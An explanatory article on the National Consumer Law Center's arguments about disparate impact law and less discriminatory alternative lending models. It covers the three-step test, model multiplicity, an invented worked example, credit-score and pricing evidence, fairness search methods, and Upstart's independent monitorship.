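# The National Consumer Law Center on disparate impact and less discriminatory alternative models in lending

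## What are disparate impact and a less discriminatory alternative model?

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States anti-discrimination law. It covers practices that apply to everyone on the same terms but harm one race, sex or age group more than another without a sufficient business reason. In credit, the doctrine developed under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the 1974 law that forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, and, until July 2026, under Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it. A less discriminatory alternative (LDA) is another practice that would meet the lender's business need with a smaller disparity. If the practice is a statistical model for approving loans, the alternative may be another model. Consumer groups, lenders and regulators disagree about what a lender must do to find it.

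The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) is a non-profit that works on consumer law for low-income people. According to its *Our Story*, it began in June 1969 at Boston College Law School with a federal grant. Much of its work supports other lawyers. It has published legal treatises since 1982, including *Credit Discrimination*, a 600-page manual that reached its eighth edition in 2022. It also acts as co-counsel in lending cases and files comments on proposed federal rules. Most of what it has said about lending models is in those comments, which openly argue for one side and rely largely on other people's studies for evidence of how the models behave.

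An underwriting model uses what a lender knows about an applicant to estimate how likely they are to repay. The lender approves applicants above some cut-off, and may use the same estimate to set the interest rate. A traditional credit score relies mainly on the borrowing and payment history in a credit report. A machine-learning model can use far more information, and a training algorithm uses past loans to determine how to combine the inputs. In a comment to federal bank regulators, the National Consumer Law Center (2021) pointed to the online lender Upstart, which had described a model with over 1,500 variables. Some were alternative data, meaning information not found in ordinary credit reports, such as test scores, degrees and the school a borrower attended.

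With that many inputs, developers may not know how a model weighs them in combination. NCLC worries about proxies, which are inputs, or combinations of inputs, that stand in for a protected trait. Deleting the race column from the data does not remove race if the model can largely infer it from college, neighbourhood and browsing habits. NCLC writes that, given enough data, almost any input can correlate with a protected characteristic. That is probably true, but an input can correlate with race and also predict repayment for other reasons, as income does. The law therefore needs a way to distinguish disparities that a lender can justify from those it can't.

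### The three-step test

Disparate treatment, the more familiar kind of discrimination, occurs when a lender treats people differently because of a protected trait, with or without ill will. Disparate impact can occur without such a difference in treatment. For example, between 1999 and 2007 the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) served as co-counsel in 11 national class actions against car-finance companies whose policies let dealers add a discretionary markup to a customer's interest rate. These policies could work without any mention of race. Yet expert analysis found that dealers were twice as likely to mark up the loans of African-American customers as those of comparable white customers, according to *NCLC highlights its top accomplishments over five decades* (2024). When dealers marked up both, the African-American customers paid significantly more. The companies settled all 11 cases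 and paid over $100 million.

The doctrine began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that education and testing requirements that kept Black workers out of better jobs were unlawful, whatever the employer's intent, unless business necessity justified them. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces how courts then treated alternatives to such requirements. Several lower courts made the employer show that no acceptable alternative existed. The Supreme Court signalled a different approach in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). It remarked in passing that even after an employer had justified a test, the worker could still point to another one that would serve the employer without a similar racial effect. That remark became the third step of the standard legal test for disparate impact.

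The National Consumer Law Center (2026) most recently set out all three steps of a disparate impact claim in a comment on housing law to the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The claimant must first identify a specific policy and prove that it causes a disparity for a protected class. NCLC calls this a formidable challenge for consumers, who rarely see a lender's internal policies and seldom know how other applicants fared. The lender must then prove that the practice is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate nondiscriminatory interests". If the lender succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice could serve those interests with a less discriminatory effect.

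Ordinary credit scores pass the second step despite very large racial disparities. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) cites research that put the median score at 743 for white people and 604 for Black people. That gap of nearly 140 points is more than enough to meet the first step. NCLC accepts that lenders may use the scores because they predict missed payments, which is a legitimate business need. A new model with the same gap and no demonstrated power to predict would fail the second step. NCLC has also argued that even where an AI model predicts well, a more traditional credit assessment could be the LDA.

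For credit, the official commentary on Regulation B used to combine the second and third steps. A practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably achieve "as well" by means "less disparate in their impact". The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reproduces the old text beside its replacement. Federal credit rules stopped recognising disparate impact on July 21, 2026, when a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took effect.

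The old credit wording requires an alternative to work "as well" as the lender's practice, while the housing wording requires only that it could serve the lender's interests. A model that predicts slightly worse than the lender's own might therefore qualify under the housing wording but fail under the old credit wording. Black and colleagues find the case law inconsistent on this point, though some of it suggests that an alternative need not be exactly as effective and may cost the defendant something.

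### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

The third step is hard to use against most business practices. A worker who objects to a hiring test has to propose a different way of choosing staff and then argue that it would have worked. Models are easier to compare because a developer can run two of them on the same data and measure the results. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) bases its legal argument on what computer scientists call model multiplicity, which means that a given prediction task almost always has several models that are equally accurate but can give different predictions for particular people.

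This happens because models make mistakes, and two models can make the same number of mistakes on different people. If there are ten applicants and the best achievable error rate is 10%, any model that good gets exactly one person wrong. That person could be any of the ten, so there are ten equally accurate models. With 100 applicants and ten mistakes, there are about 17 trillion possible patterns of mistakes. The mistakes can also fall unevenly between groups. In another illustration from Black and colleagues, two models each reach 80% accuracy on a population with equal numbers of men and women, but one selects men at a much higher rate than women and the other selects both at the same rate.

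Counting possible patterns of error doesn't produce a model, because a training algorithm can't generate every pattern on request. The practical half of the argument concerns how developers work. They choose which inputs to keep, how to divide the data between training and testing, and how many passes the algorithm makes over it, and each choice leads to a slightly different model. A developer who compares the results only for accuracy has no particular reason to end up with the model that has the smallest disparity. The "almost always" in the claim is thus a judgement about odds, based on evidence that the set of equally good models is often large. The authors acknowledge that the argument has a limit, because a model that makes few errors has few to redistribute, and a large disparity may barely change.

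Black and colleagues treat two models as equally accurate when their performance differs by no more than a threshold, ε. How big ε should be depends on the use, and two models are equivalent if the firm would regard them as interchangeable in its daily operations. A less discriminatory algorithm is a model within ε of the lender's own that meaningfully narrows the gap between groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets a positive decision. This definition is deliberately narrower than the legal concept of an LDA, which might also include a model that gives up some accuracy.

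This makes the third step more important. If a fairer and equally good model nearly always exists, then most models with a disparity are open to challenge, including those that passed the second step. Black and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" when reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate effect, and they conclude that the law should require lenders to search for one. No court had addressed the question when they made this proposal. Under the three-step test as NCLC states it, the claimant still has to show the alternative.

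### An invented example

Suppose a lender tests two models on 2,000 past applicants, half white and half Black, and knows which of them would have repaid, even those it turned down. The figures here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Black applicants approved | 420 (42%) | 480 (48%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Correct predictions | 1,700 (85.0%) | 1,690 (84.5%) |

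The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group, so it is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70 for model A and 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80 for model B. The lender uses model A, so a claimant identifies that model as the practice being challenged and shows that it approves Black applicants at 70% of the white rate, a gap far too large to be due to chance in a sample this size. That should satisfy the first step, although NCLC's version of the test sets no fixed threshold for the ratio.

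The lender answers that it needs to predict repayment and that A does so correctly for 85% of applicants. If its testing is sound, the lender has a good defence at the second step.

The claimant then produces B, which cuts the approval gap from 18 percentage points to 12 and makes ten more mistakes in 2,000, a difference in accuracy that could easily be due to chance. On those figures B looks like an LDA. But the lender can use the table to object. B approves 60 more people than A and makes ten more mistakes, so on balance 25 of the additional loans must go to people who repay and 35 to people who default. Overall accuracy gives a wrongful refusal and a bad loan the same weight, but a lender doesn't, because it earns interest on the 25 and may lose principal on the 35.

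So the outcome depends on which legal wording applies and which measure of performance the court accepts. Under the old Regulation B text, the lender would argue that B does not meet its need "as well", while under the housing text, the claimant would argue that B still serves the lender's interests, with a loss in performance the lender can bear. Black and colleagues use accuracy only as a stand-in for whatever measure suits the context, and a lender would surely want one closer to its losses. With different borrowers, the same approval rates could favor B. If all 60 of the additional loans were repaid and nothing else changed, B would be right about 88% of applicants, and the lender would have little basis for objecting to it.

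The ratio also leaves out what approved borrowers pay. If B charges its white borrowers an average of 12.0% a year and its Black borrowers 13.5%, the adverse impact ratio is still 0.80. A simple measure of price disparity is the difference between the groups' average interest rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Here it is 150 basis points, about $150 a year on a $10,000 balance. Some of that gap may reflect differences in risk, so comparing borrowers with similar credit risk is more informative.

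Even small pricing gaps can cost borrowers money. The National Consumer Law Center cites a 2019 study by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues in which Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more for home-purchase mortgages and 3.6 basis points more for refinancing because of discrimination. On a $300,000 purchase loan, 7.9 basis points is about $237 a year. NCLC considers discriminatory pricing the main risk AI now poses for many consumers, based on a 2020 paper by Andreas Fuster and colleagues on machine learning in credit markets. In that paper, the newer technology reduced racial disparities in loan rejections but increased them in interest rates, especially for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

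## What does NCLC want lenders to do, and what is its argument?

In March 2021 five federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, asked for comments on how financial institutions use AI. In its reply that July, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) called on the agencies to make creditors test their models for bias and "adopt less discriminatory alternatives to models that negatively impact protected classes", a demand it has repeated since. It wanted the tests to cover prices as well as approvals, and to continue after a lender starts using a model, because the model's results can drift as applicants change or developers revise it. NCLC also wanted lenders to check the data they get from outside vendors and to tell regulators and the public as much as possible about how their models work.

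Three years later the Treasury issued a similar request. Williamson (2024), replying for NCLC, repeated the demand in nearly the same words and added that industry self-monitoring will not work. The CFPB had accepted Upstart's assurance that the company's own tests showed no unlawful disparate impact, and had run no tests itself. Under NCLC's proposal, lenders would still do the testing, but examiners would have to check it. On the same day, NCLC and 24 other organisations sent the Treasury a stricter proposal. They wanted independent testing before a lender uses a credit model and regular audits afterwards, with steep fines and the withdrawal of systems that violate consumers' rights.

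### Testing and adoption, but no stated duty to search

NCLC does not ask for an LDA search, a deliberate effort to build and compare models to find a fairer one, in either of its own comments. That demand appears in *CFPB Tools for Ensuring That Creditors Do Not Rely on Discriminatory Models* (2022), a joint letter from two advocacy groups, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition and Upturn, and Zest AI, a company that sells underwriting software. It also appears in *Urgent Call for Regulatory Clarity* (2024), from Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports.

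NCLC has also signed joint letters that other groups led, which are weaker evidence of its own position. One was a 2021 response to the same five agencies from more than 40 organisations. The summary in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Leading Civil Rights, Consumer, and Technology Advocates Urge the Federal Financial Regulators* (2021) lists ten demands. The most important was that regulators should define "model risk" to include discriminatory outcomes for consumers as well as financial losses for the lender. The list does not include a search for alternatives, though the summary may have left out details.

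The difference matters because a lender can't adopt an alternative that nobody has found. If the claimant still has to find it, NCLC asks for little more than the existing three-step test plus a duty to measure disparities. But if a bad test result obliges the lender to find a better model, the lender in effect has a duty to search. NCLC leans towards the second reading. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) quotes LendingClub, an online lender, as saying that disparate impact "requires lenders to identify and prevent discriminatory outcomes", and it is hard to see how a lender could prevent them without trying other models. But NCLC does not say how many models a lender should try or how much accuracy it should give up.

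NCLC's policy brief *Past Imperfect* (2016) comes closest to asking for a search for less discriminatory models. In the February 2024 update, NCLC calls for algorithms designed to reduce racial disparities and recommends a technique called adversarial debiasing. A developer trains one model to predict default and a second to predict the applicant's race from the first model's output. The developer then adjusts the first model so that it still predicts default well but its output reveals as little as possible about race.

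This goes further than testing a finished model, and it is open to the CFPB's 2025 objection that disparate impact will push creditors to disadvantage some people because of a protected trait. NCLC signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's reply, *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025), which maintains that the analysis "does not require creditors to disadvantage anyone based on protected class". That claim is easier to defend when a lender chooses between two finished models than when it uses applicants' race to train one.

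Besides a fairer model, NCLC proposes in the brief to keep negative information on credit reports for three years instead of seven, cap interest on small loans at 36%, and set up a public credit registry in the CFPB that could develop its own score. CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, dismissed the 2024 edition as mostly a repackaging of old ideas. NCLC openly acknowledges that the central idea is old. The brief quotes Senator William Proxmire, who in 1969 described a "vicious cycle" in which poor credit records drove residents of segregated neighbourhoods to merchants with higher prices.

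### Why lenders should have to test

NCLC's argument starts with the data used to train lending models, which come from past borrowing and so reflect who had money. In 2022 the typical white family had $285,000 in wealth and the typical Black family had $44,900. NCLC traces much of that gap to government policy, such as the Federal Housing Administration's refusal to guarantee home loans in Black communities. A family with less savings is more likely to miss a payment after a job loss or a medical bill. The missed payment lowers its credit score and raises the price of its next loan, which makes another missed payment more likely.

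In its 2025 comment, the National Consumer Law Center points out that couples often take out a mortgage in the man's name alone. A woman who helps pay it for years gets no credit history from those payments, so a model trained on credit files will miss part of her repayment record.

A lender can accept all this and still say that it needs to know who will repay. NCLC concedes much of this point. It writes that scores work well as a measure, but objects to lenders using them to make decisions without regard to how the disparities arose. It also notes that scores rose during the pandemic, when the government was supporting household incomes, and concludes that they measure financial resources more than responsible behaviour. That is a good argument against treating scores as a judgment of character, but it is less of a reply to a lender, who loses the same amount whether a borrower defaults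 through carelessness or lack of money.

Alternative data could help people with little or no credit history. About 15% of Black and Latino consumers have no credit record, compared with 9% of white and Asian consumers. NCLC judges such data by type and is most sceptical of browsing history and social-media profiles. For its 2014 report *Big Data: A Big Disappointment for Scoring Consumer Credit Risk*, it examined what four data brokers had collected on consumers and found many errors, which people could not easily correct. Rent records can help, but if landlords also report missed payments, struggling tenants may find it harder to rent again. NCLC is most hopeful about bank-account transactions, which it says have shown "great promise in reducing racial disparities", although Williamson warns that they also reveal where people shop and get health care.

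NCLC argues that a lending model's inputs can act as proxies for race, and that outsiders cannot easily check whether they do because companies guard their models as trade secrets. Borrowers are even less able to check, since they cannot see what the lender offered to others, and personalised offers make prices harder to compare. NCLC concludes that lenders must test their models, because lenders hold the results for every applicant.

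This last step is the most convincing, because a lender can calculate an adverse impact ratio and an applicant with a single offer cannot. Testing is also needed because the earlier steps give reasons to expect a disparity but do not establish how large it will be or whether a new model will make it worse than the score it replaces.

### The evidence on scores and prices

NCLC has plenty of evidence that credit scores differ by race. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve analysed about 300,000 credit files that it had matched with Social Security records. On one of its two scales, which ran to 100, white people averaged 54.0, Hispanic people 38.2 and Black people 25.6. NCLC acknowledges that the Federal Reserve nevertheless supported credit scoring. In 2010 the Woodstock Institute, a research group, reported that 54.2% of people in mostly Black areas of Illinois scored below 620,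 compared with 16.8% in mostly white areas.

The most recent study NCLC cites is a July 2025 paper by Trevor Bakker and colleagues from the Census Bureau and Opportunity Insights, a research group. It found the gap of nearly 140 points between white and Black people, as well as median credit scores of 671 for Hispanic people and 779 for Asian people. NCLC takes this as a sign that the disparities are growing, since a 2022 comparison put the gap between Black and white people at 97 points. But the 2022 figures describe heads of household and the 2025 figures describe individuals, so although the gap is clearly large, these two studies can't show whether it has grown.

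A gap in scores also does not prove that lenders treat equally risky people differently. But removing race from the decision does not close the gap. Bankrate quotes a 2024 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in which automated systems that did not consider race were less likely to approve minority mortgage applicants than white applicants. The minority applicants also tended to have lower scores and more debt relative to what they owned. These results would help a claimant at the first step of a disparate impact case and the lender at the second.

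NCLC's evidence on machine learning itself comes mainly from two papers on loan prices, one by Fuster and colleagues and one by Bartlett and colleagues. Fuster and colleagues compared an older underwriting method with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest predicted defaults more accurately and approved more people on average. But among white Hispanic and Black borrowers, about as many lost from the change as gained. Among Asian and non-Hispanic white borrowers, the share who gained was about 10 percentage points higher, at roughly 60%. Some minority groups faced interest rates that were higher on average and varied more.

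Lenders can cite the paper for the better predictions and additional approvals, and NCLC can cite it for the wider price gap.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says the extra 7.9 and 3.6 basis points that Bartlett and colleagues attributed to discrimination came to 11.5% of lenders' average profit per loan. NCLC gives these figures immediately after stating that online "fintech" lenders "reduced but did not erase" discriminatory pricing, and does not say whether the figures describe those lenders alone or mortgage lenders generally. The figures therefore can't show how much of the extra cost comes from algorithms. If anything, the comparison favours the fintech lenders, whose pricing was less discriminatory.

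NCLC also cites older evidence in favour of automation. According to a 2002 newspaper report, the mortgage company Freddie Mac's electronic system predicted defaults better than human underwriters and increased approvals for minority groups by 29%. People discriminate too, so a fair test of a model has to compare it with whatever the lender would otherwise use.

The pricing evidence is getting old. In December 2025 NCLC was still citing the same two papers and a 2020 test of Upstart's prices, and its newer figures were about credit scores. Williamson also conceded in 2024 that it was unclear how much banks and mortgage companies used AI to underwrite loans. In a 2023 survey by the mortgage company Fannie Mae, only 7% of mortgage executives said they had deployed AI, and another 23% were trying it out. NCLC can reasonably reply that outsiders lack newer evidence because lenders don't publish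 their results. That strengthens the case for requiring lenders to test, but it isn't evidence of what the tests will find.

### When the ordinary credit score is the fairer model

NCLC argues that the traditional assessment could be the less discriminatory alternative to an AI model, although companies that sell AI underwriting often present it as the remedy for disparities in traditional scores. NCLC adds that an AI model may not improve on those scores at all, especially if nobody has tested or validated it.

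The claim is logically sound, because the third step of the test does not require the alternative to be newer or more complex. The claim also gives claimants a ready-made alternative with a long record, which they usually lack, so they would not have to build their own model.

NCLC's claim is harder to apply to the results of Fuster and colleagues. Their older method had the smaller racial gap in prices, so by that measure it looks like a less discriminatory alternative. But it had the larger gap in rejections and predicted default less accurately. Under the old Regulation B wording, a lender would have said that it did not meet the business need "as well". NCLC's claim is therefore strongest where an AI model widens the disparity without predicting noticeably better, and a lender that has not validated its model will struggle to prove that its model doesn't do this.

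The NCRC Innovation Council's *Joint Letter on Fair Lending and the Executive Order on AI*, which Upstart has published on its website, objects from the other direction. It argues that machine learning makes thorough LDA searches possible, and that lenders have sometimes struggled to reduce disparities with manual and simpler methods. Both sides can be right, because a lender might need machine learning to find the fairest model available and still be using a machine-learning model that is less fair than the score it replaced.

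### Disparate impact as a check on prediction

NCLC's second distinctive argument concerns whether credit scores work at all. ECOA and Regulation B require scoring systems that use the applicant's age to be "demonstrably and statistically sound", with detailed rules on what data to use and how to revalidate the system periodically. As NCLC explained in 2025, a lender that leaves age out does not have to meet this standard. In 2021, NCLC had described the standard as covering every credit score.

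NCLC argues that, for other systems, disparate impact in effect required lenders to have evidence that their scores worked. Any tool that draws on people's financial history is likely to produce racial disparities, so almost any such tool could face a challenge. At the second step, the lender would then have to show that the tool predicts repayment. The third step gave lenders an incentive to keep improving their scores, because a better model with a smaller disparity could make the existing one unlawful.

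Lenders lose money on bad predictions, so one could object that they don't need a law to make them want good ones. NCLC accepts that bank regulators and others have vetted today's scoring models. It worries about future models and new companies, particularly lenders that are neither banks nor mortgage companies, such as those that finance cars. The objection is also weak because a lender can profit from a tool that predicts something other than default, though NCLC does not spell this out. For example, a pricing model that identifies customers who are unlikely to shop around may help the lender earn more from them without measuring their risk.

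NCLC overstates the point when it writes that dropping disparate impact removes "any legal constraints" on tools with little predictive value. Bank supervision and the separate housing law that covers mortgages would remain. The argument is much stronger for car loans and other credit that neither covers.

In December 2025, NCLC primarily asked the CFPB to withdraw its proposal to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. If the CFPB went ahead, NCLC said, it should "at an absolute minimum" apply the soundness standard to every credit scoring and analytical tool used in underwriting, whether or not the tool considers age. Lenders would then have to validate their models even without a discrimination claim.

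The fallback would preserve only part of what NCLC wants. A model can be statistically sound and still have a large disparity that another equally sound model would avoid, and the fallback would not require a lender to measure that disparity or adopt the alternative. But it would be easier for a lender to comply with, because rules specifying what validation involves already exist. It also would not depend on whether ECOA permits disparate impact claims, which is disputed.

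### Models that cannot explain a refusal

NCLC also wants to rule out some models regardless of how they perform. ECOA requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give its reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must match the factors the lender considered. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. In 2021 NCLC wrote that lenders must re-engineer opaque models that cannot meet this standard. By 2024 Williamson had strengthened this to "reengineered or discarded". In 2022 the CFPB had similarly told creditors that they could not excuse noncompliance by saying that their technology was too complicated to understand.

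An accurate reason for a refusal lets an applicant correct a mistake in the file or improve a later application. NCLC also sees the notices as a way to detect discrimination, because a pattern of similar refusals could help fair-lending groups decide which lenders to investigate. Software that explains a model after the fact may not provide accurate reasons. After an NCLC attorney helped judge an October 2020 CFPB event where teams tried to make credit algorithms easier to explain, NCLC was unsure whether the teams' tools could identify the real reasons for a particular decision.

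Explaining refusals cannot replace testing for disparities, though, because each notice covers one applicant and a disparity appears only across many. A lender could truthfully explain every refusal and still approve Black applicants at 70% of the white rate. The two demands can also conflict. If the model with the smallest disparity is too opaque to produce accurate reasons, NCLC's position would rule it out, and the lender would have to look for a fairer model among those it can explain.

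## How is a fairer model found, and how much accuracy must a lender give up?

Lenders build and test fairer models in very different ways. They also disagree with their critics about how well a fairer model must perform, because a model with a smaller disparity often scores slightly worse on the measure the lender used to tune its existing model.

### Ways to search

The oldest method, which lenders call "drop-one", is to remove one input, retrain the model on the rest, and compare its accuracy and approval rates with the original's. The lender then restores that input and tries the next. This suits traditional models with few inputs, but a variable that widens the gap between groups often helps predict default too, so removing it reduces accuracy. As FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) explains, lenders may therefore alter an input instead.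 For example, they might count income only up to a cap, or replace it with the ratio of debt to income.

Removing inputs works less well in machine-learning models, because the remaining inputs often carry the same information. FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests financial technology, cites an experiment by Talia Gillis of Columbia Law School, who used mortgage data to predict default. Removing race and the ten inputs most correlated with it changed the gap in predicted default between white and non-white borrowers only modestly. The ordinary underwriting inputs also predicted whether a borrower was Black better than zip codes did, although lenders usually exclude zip codes as an obvious proxy for race.

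Developers can also keep the inputs and vary the training. They change a model's settings, such as the number of decision trees, train many versions, and calculate the accuracy and adverse impact ratio of each. They then choose the version with the smallest disparity among those that predict well enough. This method relies on model multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models that make different mistakes. Developers need race data only to compare the finished models.

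A developer can also build fairness into the training itself. An ordinary algorithm looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. In joint optimisation, it looks for the model with the smallest total of:

prediction error + λ × disparity

The developer chooses the weight λ. At zero, the result is the ordinary model, and as λ rises the algorithm allows more error to narrow the gap. Training with a range of weights produces several models to choose from. Adversarial debiasing, the technique NCLC recommends, instead penalises the lending model when a second model can predict race from its output. Both techniques use race during training, but the finished model can score applicants without it.

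All these methods require some information about race, if only to measure the result. Federal law generally stops lenders from collecting it, except for mortgages and small-business loans, so they usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG combines the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname with where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the estimated chance that the applicant is Black rises from 50% to 75%. The estimates are less reliable for some groups, and a search that relies on them may narrow the estimated gap more than the real one.

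### What the tests found, and what lenders do

FinRegLab tested several of these methods with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. They used a representative sample of credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four credit-card underwriting models of varying complexity. These included logistic regression, the traditional method, and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a short paper on the project. Seven technology companies, including Zest AI, built other models from the same data and recommended ways to reduce racial disparities.

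The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Removing or adjusting a few inputs made the models significantly less accurate and barely improved fairness. Automated searches produced much fairer models, with varying effects on accuracy. In FinRegLab's chart, adverse impact ratios range from roughly 0.72 to 0.80, while AUC stays between about 0.855 and 0.870. The differences in AUC are small, but even a small difference can matter to a lender with a large loan book.

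Lenders have been slow to adopt newer methods. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders test their models. Most who described a method for reducing disparities named drop-one, which one engineer called "an old school method" that no longer works. A few described searching thousands of candidates for the fairest model within 1–2% of the original's performance. One engineer's team had used an adversarial method and found it "way more impactful" than drop-one. The interviews did not cover smaller institutions. They also took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so lenders may now be searching less.

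### Upstart and its monitor

The most detailed public account of a search for a fairer model is about Upstart, an online lender whose model considers where applicants went to college. In September 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter", which signalled that the agency did not plan to act against the company over that model. It issued another in 2020. NCLC said the letters potentially gave Upstart "a free pass" on discrimination law. This slightly overstates their effect, because the CFPB (2017) reserved the right to supervise the company and to investigate whether it was complying with the letter.

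Upstart's chief executive told Congress that the company's model approved 32% more consumers than a traditional one and lowered interest rates by almost 3.5 percentage points (Girouard, 2021). It approved 86% more people with credit scores between 620 and 660. These were the company's own figures, which it had also reported to the CFPB. They suggest that the model widened access to credit, but they don't show whether another version could have done so with a smaller racial gap.

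In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test with hypothetical applicants who were identical except for their college. Upstart's model set higher prices for those from community colleges, historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed the findings. The National Consumer Law Center concluded that Upstart had failed to police its own technology, and criticised the CFPB for relying on the company's testing. Because only the college changed, the test is good evidence that the college affected the price. It can't show the size of the racial gap among real applicants, or whether graduates of those colleges were less likely to repay.

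That December, Upstart, SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the monitor to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". It did not specify how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still meet that condition.

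Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also began comparing colleges it classed as minority-serving with one another. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for minority-serving colleges, the model treated that college like any other college 10% above average.

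Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the monitor's four public reports, found no evidence that individual inputs were acting as close proxies for race, national origin or sex. However, its method could not rule out proxies among the combinations of inputs that the model creates internally. The report also found a significant gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News, and the monitor agreed that they were not unusual.

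The Student Borrower Protection Center (2024) announced that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". In its report, however, the monitor wrote that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some disparities in interest rates, but none large enough to cross its threshold for further review.

The approval gap led the monitor, Relman Colfax, to search for a less discriminatory alternative, and it found one it believed was probably viable. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so Relman Colfax recommended a way to assess future alternatives instead of recommending the one it had found. Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative was accurate enough.

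Suppose Upstart's model scores 80.0 on an accuracy scale, but its true performance could plausibly be from 79 to 81. A fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score is within what the monitor called the "uncertainty interval" of the existing model. Upstart would instead compare the two models directly on the same applicants, which cancels out much of the random variation. It might find that the fairer model is worse by 0.5, give or take 0.2, and reject it.

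Upstart's method is better for establishing whether one model is less accurate than another. But with enough applicants, even a difference too small to affect the business will be statistically significant. The monitor's rule has a different weakness, because the width of the interval reflects how precisely someone can measure the model's performance rather than how much a loss of accuracy would cost the lender.

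Relman Colfax also found that a potential alternative performed almost identically to Upstart's model at predicting default alone. Upstart's measure also included early repayment, which affects how much interest a loan earns. The company argued that it needed the most accurate predictions possible because the banks and investors that fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor's estimates of the effect on the business were mixed.

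The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart had accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for a fairer model whenever a significant gap pushed the adverse impact ratio below 0.90. Citing operating costs, it planned to use its new adversarial method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor wanted the method used when the ratio fell below 0.90. Upstart said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

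### How much accuracy is too much to lose?

Some lenders will not give up any accuracy for a fairer model. Black, Bogen and colleagues heard of modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, because the original scored 0.50. Relman Colfax warned that if lenders insist on equal performance, they will rarely adopt a fairer model and the testing may become "window-dressing".

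Critics also point out that lenders tolerate larger losses of accuracy elsewhere. One interviewee asked why a lender that lets a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The comparison is persuasive but incomplete, because a lender may tolerate gradual deterioration only because rebuilding a model is expensive, and a model that starts out less accurate may deteriorate as well.

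The Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports wanted the CFPB to prefer a "comparably effective" standard for alternatives over a stricter test of equal effectiveness. They suggested accepting any alternative whose performance falls within the range a developer already considers normal, but thought it might be too early for an explicit standard.

The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC) has proposed an "accommodation ratio", which FinRegLab describes as the percentage reduction in disparity divided by the percentage points of accuracy lost. Lenders would have to adopt any model with a ratio of at least 2. Model B in the invented example from the first section cuts the approval gap by a third and loses half a percentage point of accuracy, so its ratio is about 67. A lender would have to adopt it even though more than half of the extra loans end in default. The ratio is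 simple to calculate, but it treats every mistake as equally costly and does not limit the total loss.

Lenders also argue that accuracy helps borrowers. Upstart (2021) said in a filing to the federal agencies that four in five Americans who have taken out a loan have never defaulted, yet fewer than half have access to prime credit. More accurate models can find more of these reliable borrowers. A less accurate model may also lead to defaults among the people it was meant to help. In the invented example, 35 of the 60 additional Black borrowers default. Lenders can check for this by counting defaults in each group, which is more useful than a single accuracy figure.

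### Does a search that uses race break the law?

A lender may worry that using race to reduce a disparate impact would itself be disparate treatment. A lawyer at one bank told Black, Bogen and colleagues that people in the industry did not think they could use demographics directly in building a model. Many lenders therefore give race data only to a separate compliance team. At one firm, developers could not see the results of a failed test, so they knew they had to change the model but not how.

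The main reply is that race plays no part in the decision on any individual application, so two people with identical files get the same score whatever their race. FinRegLab reports that some in the industry still see a substantial legal risk, because race has influenced how the algorithm weighs everyone's information. Black, Bogen and colleagues do not consider these methods disparate treatment, but they leave the legal argument to other work.

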